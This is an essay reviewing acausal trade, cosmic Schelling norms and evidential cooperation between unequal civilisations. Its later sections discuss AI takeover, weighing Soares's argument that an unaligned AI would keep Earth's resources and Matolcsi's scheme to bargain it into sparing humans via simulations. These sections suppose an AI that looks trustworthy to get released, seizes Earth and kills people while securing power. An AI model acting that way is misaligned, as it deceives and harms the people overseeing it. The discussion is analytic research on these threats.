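Critch thinks statistics alone doesn't explain Version C. Walking across Paris takes effort, so people who doubt that the meeting will succeed may stay where they are. In a larger group, each person is more confident about the most popular place and so more willing to walk there. Everyone else knows this, which makes them more confident and more willing too. Critch calls this the *Schelling participation effect* and says it begins only once people's confidence passes some minimum.

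A simple example shows why a starting point is needed. Suppose ten people are deciding whether to walk to the Eiffel Tower. The first will go whatever happens, the second will go if she expects at least one other person to go, the third if he expects at least two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. If they all know this about each other, all ten go. But if the first person also needs to expect company, there are two equally stable outcomes: everyone goes, or everyone stays at home.

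In Paris, the process starts because the Eiffel Tower is famous. Distant civilisations have no landmarks in common, so they would need something else to start it.

### The Schelling version of a question

Critch generalizes this. Suppose the members of a population P each answer a question Q by choosing from a fixed list. They answer separately, with little or no communication, and it is common knowledge that they are all trying to give the most common answer. The *Schelling version* of Q, written S(P,Q), is the question of which answer would be most common in P under these conditions.

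This definition is circular, since the most common answer depends on what everyone thinks the most common answer is. But the respondents can still start by thinking about Q. For example, a person asked whether Asia is big might wonder, compared to what? But almost anyone would say yes if asked how a large group of people would answer when they were all trying to agree.

The Schelling answer can change with the population. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the historic heart of the city and the point from which France measures its roads. When the commenter asked Google's Gemini model, it answered the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Another commenter noted that tourists in New York know the Empire State Building but may not know the information booth at Grand Central. Someone who belongs to several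 populations may face several different Schelling answers. Critch agrees and says much of the hard work of moral reasoning lies in balancing them.

For moral questions, he is most interested in a population that includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. He calls the result the *cosmic* Schelling version of the question. Its respondents have no common history or culture, so they share only whatever it takes to be a civilisation and the knowledge that the others have only this to go on.

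### Why "stealing is bad" might be the answer

Critch's main example is whether stealing is good or bad. "Bad" here means only that stealing counts against an action, all else being equal. He defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who will control what. Predation and parasitism don't count if everyone involved can anticipate them. His argument has five steps:

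1. It is easy to argue that stealing is bad. Anything that keeps plans and resources needs some of them to stay put, whether it is a cell, a computer or a civilisation. Most civilisations, weighted by population, would therefore develop some norm against stealing.
2. It is hard to argue that stealing is good. Where everyone accepted that view, every group would have to spend heavily on guarding its resources from every other group. The exceptions are societies with no separate parts, or societies that mean something else by "stealing".
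3. This difference is easy to notice, because the first argument is short and general while the second needs contrived assumptions.
4. The respondents are trying to agree. Each expects the others to notice the difference as well, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

The argument also relies on what Critch calls *scale invariance*. A norm against stealing helps individuals live together, and it does the same for groups and for groups of groups. Norms that work at every scale tend to support larger civilisations, which make up more of the population.

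Critch admits that the first steps are close to obvious. They have to be, because respondents couldn't reach the same answer through an argument that few of them would find. The less obvious claim is that people can be much more confident about the Schelling version of a question than about the question itself.

He makes the same five-step argument for mutually beneficial trade, which he defines as an exchange that helps each party to survive, grow or reproduce. Acausal partners can't send each other anything that would help with that, so his argument doesn't directly cover their trades. A weaker party would have to assume that other civilisations extend the norm to acausal trade.

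Critch's argument shows why civilisations in contact would condemn stealing, but one commenter sees no argument that it is bad for a civilisation to steal from another it has no causal connection to. Successful civilisations might carry their ordinary norms over to this case. Critch replies that people will eventually settle on a broader notion of causation, based on computation, and that the distinction between causal and acausal dealings will then no longer matter morally.

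A further comment concerns whether civilisations that adopted this notion would survive or grow any better. It's hard to see why they would, since a civilisation gains no causal benefit from respecting parties who can never reach it. If the norm does extend to such parties, the most likely reason is that the rule is easier to keep without an exception for them.

### Recognising a norm and following it

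Critch distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and following it. Suppose 1% of the cosmic population follows the norm "X is good" to some extent, almost nobody follows "X is bad", and the other 99% follow neither. "X is good" could still be the Schelling answer if it is easy to work out that it is the more useful norm. He also remembers communities where anyone trying to match the majority on a survey would have said that premarital sex was bad, though most people there were having it.

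A weaker party can therefore learn from a Schelling answer what other civilisations would probably recognise as good conduct, but not the probability r that they will reciprocate, which determines whether giving is worthwhile. Critch offers some reason for optimism about r, because an agent that follows simple and widely accepted norms is easier for others to recognise as a partner. This leaves open whether a much stronger party would care.

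Critch's answers also don't settle how much to give, since a choice between "good" and "bad" doesn't specify an amount. The parties might look for an obvious number. One half would look simple in any counting system, whereas 10% is a round number mainly because people count in tens. But parties with very unequal resources might still disagree about what to halve.

### When the weaker party can't follow the majority's reasons

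The essay includes an example that shows how unequal computing power could defeat this method. Suppose that, when asked a moral question directly, the population divides as follows:

| Share of the population | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Good | Simple |
| 20% | Bad | Simple |
| 70% | Good | Complex |

In total, 80% say "good". But a reasoner who can follow only the simple reasons sees twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", and would probably give "bad" as the Schelling answer. Critch thinks there is a case that "good" is the right answer, because more successful civilisations may be better at understanding and selecting norms, but he adds that "you and I" might guess wrongly if the reasoning is too hard for us.

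The participation effect could make this mistake worse. Elsewhere in the essay, Critch imagines a reasoner who thinks she understands how 10% of respondents would answer, and expects nine tenths of those to say "stealing is bad". From this she can conclude only that between 9% and 99% of the whole population would say so. Critch suggests that if her reasoning was simple, others will have reasoned the same way, so she can become more confident. In the 10/20/70 example, a weak reasoner understands 30% of the population and finds two thirds of them answering "bad". The same argument would make her more confident in an answer that may be wrong.

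The winning answer depends on what the stronger reasoners expect of each other. Suppose the 30% who can't follow the complex reason all say "bad". If the other 70% expect each other to say "good", they all say it, and "good" wins by 70 to 30. But if they expect each other to choose the answer that everyone can find, they all say "bad", and the whole population agrees. Both outcomes are stable because, in each, everyone who understands the situation gives the most common answer. The stronger parties could therefore bring the weaker ones into the agreement by choosing the simpler answer, but they would have to give up the one they think is better supported.

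If only 40% of the population could follow the complex reason, they would have no such choice, because the other 60% would say "bad" and outvote them. How much weaker reasoners matter therefore depends on how civilisations are weighted. Critch weights them by population, so very large ones count for much more. If large civilisations also tend to have more computing power, answers that weaker reasoners can't find will win more easily under this weighting.

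### Which norms are simple enough?

To avoid this problem, the weaker party needs norms whose short arguments still hold up after a stronger party has thought about them for much longer. A short argument alone isn't enough. In the 10/20/70 example, "bad" had one too, but most of the population rejected it for a reason the weaker reasoners couldn't follow.

Critch acknowledges that he can't rule out a longer argument that reverses even "stealing is bad", though he observes that simple attempts to construct one usually fail. Those failures are some evidence against such an argument, but a weak reasoner can only try short ones. He also speculates that mathematicians might one day use induction on argument length to prove that no argument of *any* length would reverse certain norms, but so far he has proposed no structure for such a proof.

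How confidently we can predict other civilisations' reasoning also depends on the concepts in the question. Any intelligent being probably understands the difference between dead and alive, or true and false. Critch contrasts these concepts with those in the question of whether it is bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. He speculates that the cosmic answer is yes, but he is less confident about how other civilisations would reason because the question involves punishment, love, sex and maleness, some of which depend on human biology and history.

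Critch is more confident about norms against lying, stealing and killing, and norms in favour of honesty, healing and mutually beneficial trade. Even these are simple only as general rules, and he doesn't expect easy agreement about exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. A weaker party that relied on these norms would be safer in ordinary cases than in those where a stronger party might see a justification for breaking them that the weaker party couldn't see.

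Stronger parties may have some reason to keep the norms simple. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that nearly everyone would want to avoid norms that can't be discovered in the time available, and that the norms therefore probably tolerate civilisations that need time to work them out. But one commenter on the 2026 essay suspects that a civilisation must be able to model the acausal economy before it can take part.

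Both could be right, because different kinds of participation require different amounts of modelling. A civilisation needs very little computing power to see that most others would condemn stealing, but it would need far more to work out what a particular distant civilisation would offer in return for an unusual favour. A weak civilisation might therefore be able to follow the common norms, and benefit when others do, while missing most of the complicated trades.

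### Human biases and unknown facts

A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* accepts that abstract reasoning is more practical than simulation, and that it helps to think about the acausal economy as a whole. But the reviewer doubts that human moral philosophy is a good guide to its norms. Human ethics probably contains biases from human nature and life on Earth, and the norms of other civilisations may also reflect facts about the cosmos that nobody here knows. The reviewer gives the example that, for all we know, most civilisations have some reason to hate logarithmic spirals and we are breaking a norm against them.

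In his later essay, Critch addresses the worry about bias by asking what norms a civilisation needs to function, rather than what imagined aliens would like. He also suggests looking for conclusions that conflict with human intuitions, to check whether the reasoning is even-handed.

These precautions help against bias but not against missing facts. A careful reasoner who doesn't know about the spirals will still leave them out, and so will every other civilisation that lacks the same fact. The last column of the table about crowds shows this case, where adding more members doesn't help. Another commenter suggests that misaligned AIs, created by accident, might make up most of the acausal economy. If so, reasoning from what human societies need to function could also be misleading for that reason.

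People may disagree about which imagined civilisations to include in the population. Critch suggests starting with any population that seems suitably general, asking which populations its members would consider general, and taking the average. Repeating this might produce a population that everyone could accept as a compromise.

A commenter worries that the process would instead converge on beings who think that only they exist. The commenter gives no numbers, but suppose such beings start as 1% of the population, and everyone else gives them a weight of 1% in each round. Because they give all their weight to themselves, their share keeps growing, reaching about 64% after 100 rounds and approaching 100% after many more.

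Critch replies that civilisations do better when their members recognise that others exist and are useful, which is a reason to expect few such beings at the start. But with the numbers above, starting with fewer would only slow the process, so Critch's method would need a further rule to exclude them.

### The case for boundaries

The reviewer finds it somewhat plausible that boundaries are central to acausal norms, but says Critch has produced few compelling mathematical models to support the idea. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to supply some of that support. It connects boundaries to game theory and to active inference, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, to explain why agents would preserve boundaries over time. But it compares how well individuals do in environments with and without boundaries, and acausal traders share no environment.

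Without a formal model, it is hard to say how strong the norm would be or when other considerations would outweigh it. Critch's informal argument does show why the idea would occur to many civilisations. An idea that occurs to everyone can serve as a Schelling point even if nobody can prove much about it, but proofs would give a weaker party more reason to rely on it.

### Would other civilisations ask the same question?

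Critch considers a civilisation that forbids stealing among its own members but is happy to steal from everyone else. He argues that it could still recognise "stealing is bad" as the cosmic answer, even if it ignored the norm. A commenter replies that the civilisation would find the question unnatural because it combines stealing from insiders with stealing from outsiders. If asked about each separately, the civilisation would expect others to agree that the first is bad and the second is good.

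Critch agrees that people should test questions by splitting them, but he does not think that doing so changes the answer. Two groups that steal from each other usually belong to a larger system, which suffers from the conflict just as a group suffers when its members steal from each other. He concedes that if respondents had to say whether it is *better* to steal from outsiders or from insiders, the Schelling answer might be "outsiders".

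His reply is persuasive for groups that share a larger system. Civilisations that can never affect each other don't share one in any ordinary sense, so his reply applies less to them than to any other outsiders.

Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, doubts more generally that every civilisation would have a norm against stealing. When he writes software with AI agents, he often terminates an agent that is going in the wrong direction and takes back its resources. A civilisation might work the same way, with countless agents serving one central intelligence, and might have taken over its planet by conquest. It could consider stealing good, because asking for permission wastes resources, or the question might never arise. Dai concludes that people care about stealing partly because they can't create agents that share their values exactly.

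Critch questions whether the example involves stealing, because if a controller overrides an agent at most of its steps, it is more natural to treat the two as a single agent. He also denies having chosen stealing because it matters to humans. He began with a mathematical description of agents and their boundaries, noticed that agents which persist tend to have their boundaries respected, and then looked for an English word for taking something across a boundary. Finally, he asks what real civilisations would say about stealing if they were all trying to agree about it, but does not claim that they are.

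This last reply protects the essay's argument but makes it less useful for trade. Everyone in the thought experiment receives the same question, whereas distant civilisations would need to find a Schelling point among questions before they could converge on an answer. Dai's example suggests that the questions humans find obvious may not be obvious elsewhere.

Starting from boundaries might reduce this problem, because every agent has some boundary between itself and its surroundings. But a civilisation like the one Dai describes might think that only its own boundary matters.

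### Trades that norms can't replace

The commenter who compared norms to concepts like "government" and "economy" suggested that a party could run one rough simulation of the whole collection of civilisations and deals to learn which sorts of deal to make. Another commenter replied that the collection probably has no overall order, so benefiting from trade with *arbitrary* partners generally requires a perfectly accurate simulation of them. The first commenter accepted that this could be true, since some of the stronger arguments for useful simplifications depend on the physics of our own universe.

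A weaker party can ignore civilisations whose conduct it can't predict, and act only on what it expects from those that follow simple norms. If such civilisations are common enough, the calculation with N partners shows that the weaker party could gain from giving even though most others never reciprocate.

But the weaker party would lose the gains from more specialised trades. In Ngo's example, one society values happiness and the other values relationships, and each gains because it knows what the other wants. A norm that nearly every civilisation could discover would not cover either value.

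## Can correlation or a later successor do the modelling instead?

A weak civilisation may work out which norms others would recognise and still not know how many of them follow those norms. Its own decision is one piece of evidence about this that requires no model of anyone else. If civilisations elsewhere reason much as it does, many of them will probably reach the same conclusion about giving.

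*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to a universe too large to explore. The proposal is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Among the vast number of civilisations that probably exist, some reason alike but want different things. If one of them promotes the others' values whenever doing so takes few resources, that is evidence that similar reasoners do the same, and some of those will be able to help it.

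The agent has to estimate what the others value to know how to help them, but it doesn't have to simulate anybody. Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what others value. He also wants to make sure that our descendants cooperate in this way, because they will be smarter and so better at finding out what others want.

### How much correlation is enough?

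*Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden 2023) starts with a simple case in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If Alice's cooperating raises the probability that Bob cooperates by d, she gains an average of 3d − 1 dollars by cooperating. She therefore comes out ahead on average if d is above one third. If d is 0.5, her average gain is 50 cents.

She should decide based on how much the probability that Bob cooperates varies with her choice, not on how high that probability is. If Bob would cooperate 90% of the time whatever she did, she should keep her dollar.

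The threshold is lower when one gift reaches several people. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's experiment, each of 20 players either gives $2 to every other player or takes $5. Let d be how much more likely each other player is to give if this player gives than if this player takes the $5. Giving then raises the amount the player expects to receive from the others by 19 × $2 × d = $38d, which exceeds the forgone $5 if d is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

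### What knowledge does to the evidence

In a variation that Oesterheld calls the *Devious postal worker*, a player is about to post a card that says "cooperate". The postal worker reads it and tells her that the staff, who have become nearly perfect at predicting the answers, are confident that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about the others from her own choice, so she has no evidential reason to cooperate. The same would be true if the worker had said that all 19 would cooperate.

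Every player hears a forecast like this, so nearly everyone defects. Each player could use the information to her own advantage, but they are all worse off for having it. Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

The effect is gradual. Return to Alice and Bob, and suppose that Bob cooperates with probability 80% if Alice does and 20% if she doesn't. Before deciding, she receives a forecast that he will cooperate. The forecast is equally reliable whatever she does:

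| Accuracy of the forecast | Chance that Bob cooperates if Alice does | Chance that he cooperates if she doesn't | Alice's average gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 80% | 20% | $0.80 |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | $0.32 |
| 90% | 97% | 69% | −$0.16 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96% | −$0.89 |

Her gain is the same if the forecast is that he will defect. Once its accuracy passes about 87%, she should keep her dollar.

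A stronger party with an accurate simulation of the weaker one is in the bottom row or below it. If the weaker party realises that the stronger one is an ordinary evidential reasoner and has simulated it, it can expect the stronger party to defect whatever it does. Its own choice is then no evidence about the stronger party's, even though it can't compute that choice, so neither side gives.

Oesterheld proposes an updateless remedy. If all the players commit to cooperating before the postal worker speaks, the forecast of mass defection can't be self-fulfilling.

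A stronger party might instead choose to avoid information about the weaker one. Finnveden notes in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an evidential reasoner sometimes does better by avoiding information, because its similarity to others may mean that they avoid it too. The weaker party couldn't check whether its partner had done this, so it would have to judge whether reasoners like itself would avoid the information if they had the computing power to get it.

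### When the parties differ in what they can do

Unequal resources are less of an obstacle than unequal knowledge. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain if Bob transfers more than $2, and Bob expects to gain if he transfers less than $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

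In general, let c_A be the influence Alice thinks she has over Bob's choice, and c_B the influence he thinks he has over hers. Call the benefit Alice can provide per unit of cost to herself her *leverage*, L_A, and let L_B be Bob's. If at least one of them can adjust the size of the gift, there is a deal that both prefer to no deal exactly when

c_A × c_B × L_A × L_B > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. Neither party's total wealth appears in the formula, so a poor party can take part if it can do something its partner values at little sacrifice to itself. But if Bob learns enough about Alice to reduce c_B from 0.5 to 0.3, the product falls to 0.75 and no deal is possible. If he can compute her choice, c_B is zero, and so is the product, however large the leverage.

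The calculation changes in a very large universe, because Alice's own gift is tiny compared with everything else her decision is evidence about. Many other agents share her values, and if she gives, more of them probably give too. Each of their gifts is a loss by her standards. Finnveden therefore divides each party's influence over the other kind of agent by its influence over its own kind.

Suppose paperclip makers and staple makers have an influence of 0.1 on each other, and their combined leverage is 6. For one isolated pair, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, so they can't trade. If there are huge numbers of both, and each agent has an influence of only 0.2 on its own kind, the product is (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so they can trade. The number of agents of each kind doesn't affect the result, provided they agree about the numbers.

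So the absolute strength of the correlation matters less than whether it is nearly as strong between agents with different values as between agents with the same ones. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. If influence were 0.5 within each group and 0.05 between them, the combined leverage would have to exceed 100. A large gap in computing power could widen this difference, since the stronger party may reason in ways the weaker one has never thought of. Finnveden leaves open whether a crude attempt at this reasoning is evidence about what more sophisticated agents do, because they may revise the method considerably.

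### When the parties differ in what they believe

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the problem as bargaining between types of agent, each with its own values, situation and beliefs about how common the other types are. A type benefits from a compromise if it expects to gain more from the other types' concessions than it loses from its own, with each type's concessions weighted by how common it believes that type to be. An agent that thinks three quarters of all agents are of its own type therefore needs each concession it receives to be worth more than three times what it gives up.

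Treutlein applies this to two types with equal resources, each of which gets diminishing returns from spending on its own values. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, the model gives these results at the fairest compromise:

| Share of agents that each type believes to be of the other type | Resources each gives to the other's values | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
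| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains fall quickly because each side gives less and also expects fewer others to reciprocate. They fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic utility. Treutlein writes that different beliefs "can put a tax on trade", and such differences seem likely between unequal parties. A civilisation might take its own existence as evidence that its type is common. A stronger party could also have better reasons for its estimate but be unable to share them.

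A party with little leverage may even lose when others cooperate. In an example from Finnveden, two players can each press a button that gives the other player $3 but costs the presser and a bystander $1 each. If both press, each player gains $2 and the bystander loses $2. The bystander can also press a button, paying $1 to give each player $1. But even if all three press their buttons and then share the money, the bystander must lose at least $1 for the two players to do as well as they would by cooperating without the bystander. Treutlein discusses the general problem of groups that do better by leaving someone out.

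### Helping those who can't help back

Oesterheld argues that evidential cooperation doesn't require reciprocity, unlike ordinary trade, where a party with nothing to offer gets nothing. In his view, an agent should help similar reasoners who can't repay it, because doing so is evidence that others will help it when it can't repay them.

Finnveden extends this from unequal resources to unequal knowledge. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on the right. Before deciding, each learns what the person on the right did, so each can have evidential influence only over the person on the left. If Alice pays Carol, on her right, that is evidence that Bob, on her left, will pay Alice. So Alice should help Carol, who can influence her, even though she can't influence Carol in return.

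With only two parties, this doesn't help. The weaker party may have some influence over the stronger, but the stronger party's gift would not be evidence that anyone will give it something in return. Finnveden thinks this works only if the parties form a closed circle or an endless line.

Computing power could create such a line if each civilisation could simulate the one below it but not the one above. If a civilisation gives to the one below, that is evidence that the one above will give to it. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have no reason to give. But if giving loses a civilisation 1 unit of value, receiving gains it 10, and it has an influence of 0.5 over any civilisation above it, it should give as long as it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that a stronger one exists. This extension is speculative because Finnveden's general results exclude cases where agents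 predict each other, with the circle as his only exception.

Finnveden also argues that an evidential reasoner designing a successor would want it to benefit those whose choices were correlated with the reasoner's own, and not those whose choices are correlated only with the successor's. A weak civilisation that reasons this way would therefore want its powerful descendants to repay the parties it had hoped to influence.

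A later successor may learn too much before it commits to a trade. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from an agreement that whoever gains it will help the other. If they learn who has power before they bind themselves, the winner no longer has a reason to help. Whether a successor can do the modelling therefore depends largely on whether it would still keep such an agreement after learning the outcome.

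### Soares on what an AI would owe humanity

People have discussed repayment by successors mostly in connection with the fear that humans will build an AI that is more powerful than they are and doesn't share their values. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory gives humans no claim on such an AI.

Some had hoped that an AI that reasons updatelessly would cooperate with humanity by leaving it a few stars. Soares replied that such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. An AI that wants only paperclips will normally defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's.

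Humans could be in the same position as the rock. Suppose they inspect an AI they can't fully understand, guess that there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe, and release it because of that guess. They would also have released an AI that looked the same to them but intended to keep everything. The AI would therefore give up half the universe and gain nothing by keeping the bargain. It would benefit from honesty only if humans understood it well enough to tell whether it would keep its word, and Soares thinks that anyone who could do that could probably build an AI that shared human values instead.

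This is also a problem for the rule that a weaker party should give when the probability of reciprocation, r, is above k/b. A stronger party receives the gift whether or not it reciprocates, unless the weaker party can tell which ones do.

Humans also couldn't compensate the AI out of what it left them. If the AI gave them half the universe and they later turned 1% of the universe into paperclips for it, it would end up with 51% when it could have had 100%.

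### Matolcsi's reply

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that the compensation come instead from worlds where humans build an AI that shares their values and then settle a large part of the universe.

These successful humans would simulate many civilisations on the verge of building powerful AI. In some simulations, an AI with other values would take over. If it then modified itself so that it would never harm the humans on its Earth, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed the humans, or first tried to find out whether it was in a simulation, it would get at most a computer to run on.

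An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it assigns probability s to being in one, then by sparing the humans it gains an average of 10 × s planets and loses an average of 1 − s. So it should spare them if s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The weaker party's successor thus becomes the simulator, and it deals with the stronger party while that party is still young. Once an AI is powerful enough to be sure it is in the real world, it has no reason to accept the deal, so Matolcsi requires it to bind itself before then. The deal depends on the AI's ignorance, much as cooperation does in the postal worker's game.

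Soares and others objected that the number of simulations doesn't matter. If an AI cares about the total number of paperclips across all worlds, its decision should depend only on how much humans would give it and how likely they were to succeed. Matolcsi largely agrees, and describes the scheme as an acausal trade between the worlds where humans succeed and those where they fail. He would run the simulations anyway, in case the AI reasons more like a causal decision theorist and takes the chance that it is in a simulation more seriously than a trade with another world.

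### What sparing humanity would cost

If the share of worlds that are successful is w, the AI gains from the trade when those worlds give it more than (1 − w)/w planets for each planet it gives up. When w is 10%, the threshold is nine planets.

Matolcsi acknowledges that the AI might lose much more than one planet. Using the Earth as a factory could let it expand sooner, and distant galaxies pass out of reach while it waits. He estimates that a year's delay would cost it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. The successful humans would then have to pay at least these shares of their own universe:

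| Share of worlds where humans succeed | If sparing humans costs the AI one part in 100 million |
|---|---|
| 50% | One part in 100 million |
| 10% | About one part in 11 million |
| One in a million | 1% |
| One in a billion | Ten times everything they have |

A commenter on Matolcsi's post thinks the delay understates what the AI would give up by leaving humans alone, because they would also have time to build a rival AI. Matolcsi concedes that the AI might kill many people while securing its position, and that his scheme wouldn't prevent this.

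Soares doubts that there are enough successful worlds to provide their side of the trade. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world constantly splits into branches. Someone who is 20% confident of success shouldn't conclude that 20% of the branches starting from today succeed, because she may not know whether nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total, and all their resources might not be enough to trade for a single star for the others.

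Matolcsi answers that the successful civilisation needn't have branched off recently, as long as it resembles ours enough for its people to have the same idea. He and another commenter add that if quantum luck made so little difference, one person's work on AI safety could make hardly any difference either, since even that person's birth depended on such luck. Soares replies that he meant the figure as the point at which the trade could no longer secure a star, not as an estimate, and that 75 events would very likely be enough going back 50 years.

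Soares thinks going back further creates another difficulty. More distant relatives are more likely to survive, but they have many more lost civilisations to rescue and less reason to care about any particular one. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of successful to failed worlds matters, because a larger family of civilisations also contains more rescuers. That seems right if the rescuers are as willing to save distant relatives as close ones.

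The successful humans would also have to know what to reward the AIs with, since some might want paperclips and others gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests rewarding different values in proportion to how often AIs with those values arise. Each AI could then expect its own values to receive a share of the reward.

### Would the successors keep the promise?

Matolcsi worries that his future self may judge the bargain differently. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems worthwhile. A million years after a happy outcome, he might think it wastes ten planets to save one that isn't his.

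A commenter on the post compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever becomes rich, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replies that the adult would probably honour a solemn vow to spend one part in 100 million of the money. The commenter doubts this too, because future people who want as much happiness as possible may value each extra planet as highly as the last, so giving up even a tiny fraction would be a real loss to them.

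The successor is like the agent in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed. To carry out its side of the trade, it would probably have to be updateless or built to respect its parent's correlations. Even an updateless successor might decline if it only wanted to fill the universe with happiness. Matolcsi agrees that giving up ten planets for one is a bad deal by that standard.

However, the promise doesn't have to be certain. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the successors will keep it, the successors can offer twice as much. Not everyone has to take part, either. If the people alive today divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. Matolcsi needs a small minority who care more about particular people than about the total amount of happiness, and it would be surprising if there were no such people.

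### Rival buyers

Agents other than humanity's successors might also make offers. Soares imagines an AI in another branch that would make paperclips in return for staples. A commenter suggests that the winning AI could run simulations of its younger self and reward the copies that ignored the humans. If it was very likely to win, it would have far more resources for this than the humans would.

Matolcsi replies to the commenter that most of the resources would go to the reward, not the simulation. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up several planets to gain one, whereas some humans would give up many to save the Earth. This is a good reply for the case where an AI bids against humans for its younger self's cooperation, but other bidders might also offer a lot.

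Even so, rival buyers wouldn't necessarily outbid humanity. The AI has a great many planets, so it can make a buyer's staples on one other than the Earth. Rival offers would lead it to demand more in exchange for the Earth only if they were for so many planets that it had to turn some down. They are a greater threat if they concern something there is only one of, such as what the AI does in its first year.

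As part of his case, Soares had argued that simulators couldn't work out which civilisations had really existed, and so would spread what they offered in trade over countless imaginary ones. He accepted that this was wrong after a private discussion with Matolcsi. Simulators could, for instance, watch for real civilisations in their own region that were about to launch a dangerous AI.

But Soares points out that in that case they wouldn't need to pretend that anything was a simulation. They could reveal themselves and buy the humans, or stored copies of their minds, from the AI. He thinks the buyers would more probably be aliens than humanity's successors, and that some would want the humans for their own purposes. He concedes that a non-negligible share of the buyers might act from something like a contractual obligation. People would then survive partly because they were willing to do the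 same for others.

One commenter on Matolcsi's post observes that trades of this kind can only multiply success that humans achieve somewhere. If humans never succeed anywhere, their successors have nothing to offer, and the weaker party has to hope that someone else will compensate the stronger one or that the stronger one has its own reasons for restraint.

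## Why would a much stronger party keep its side?

A stronger party could work out what a norm requires, agree that it is good, and break it anyway. Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and following a norm. In the discussion under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he adds that a norm can even have no adherents. His example is the norm that it is good to eat three grams of uranium in applesauce on Tuesdays at 3:05. He is fairly sure that nearly every cosmic Schelling norm has some adherents, but they may be few.

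The weaker party should base its estimate of the probability of reciprocation, r, only on how many stronger parties adhere to a norm of returning gifts. If 95% of stronger parties recognise the norm, 60% endorse it and 4% adhere to it, r is 4%. A weaker party that needs r to be above 10% should then withhold its gift, however sure it is of the Schelling answer.

Critch doesn't expect agents to follow the norms just because they recognize them. In *Acausal normalcy* he notes that humans treat each other badly in many ways despite the norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them either. When a commenter on the later essay asked why anyone would act on the cosmic answer instead of their own considered morality, he replied that it should be one consideration among others. A weaker party needs that consideration to outweigh whatever the stronger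 one gains by ignoring it.

Some stronger parties might keep their side out of decency. Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) describes a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with several people, all of whom want the window open. The traveller may have a moral reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it against their wishes. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to recognise such reasons, but it may act on them only if it has moral motives. A stronger party without such motives would need to benefit from keeping its side.

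### What the weaker party can offer

In an acausal trade, the stronger party can't reach the weaker one's territory and take what it wants, so it may have to give something in return. Bostrom thinks powerful civilisations may care about regions they don't control, for example because they care about the individuals who live there. They can still influence such a region indirectly, by cooperating conditionally with its inhabitants.

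Suppose the stronger party loses 1 unit of value by giving, and gains 10 if the weaker party gives. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a suitable partner exists, and a 50% chance that such a partner gives. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, which is more than the 1 unit it loses, so the trade looks worthwhile.

But the stronger party might get some of that gain without reciprocating. If the partner would give with probability 30% even if parties like the stronger one never reciprocated, reciprocating adds only 20 percentage points to that probability. The expected gain from reciprocating is then 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 unit the stronger party gives up. Reciprocating adds nothing for an evidential reasoner that has already simulated its partner. The prospect of gain is therefore a reason to reciprocate only if the stronger party chooses its policy before simulating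 its partner and weaker parties can tell, at least roughly, how parties like it behave.

What the stronger party will pay also depends on how much the weaker one has. Suppose the stronger party controls a million units of resources, and each weaker party offers 10% of its own. Every unit offered is worth 10 to the stronger party, and reciprocating raises its chance of receiving the gift by 20 percentage points. It can then afford to return up to 2 units for each unit offered:

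| Weaker party's resources | Its gift | Most the stronger party would return | Share of the stronger party's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.0002% |

As the weaker party's resources shrink, the share of the stronger party's resources it receives shrinks in proportion. But the most it can get back relative to its own resources stays the same. In every row, it gives up 10% of its resources and receives at most the equivalent of 20% of them. So being small doesn't by itself prevent the weaker party from gaining, although the stronger party may return far less than the maximum.

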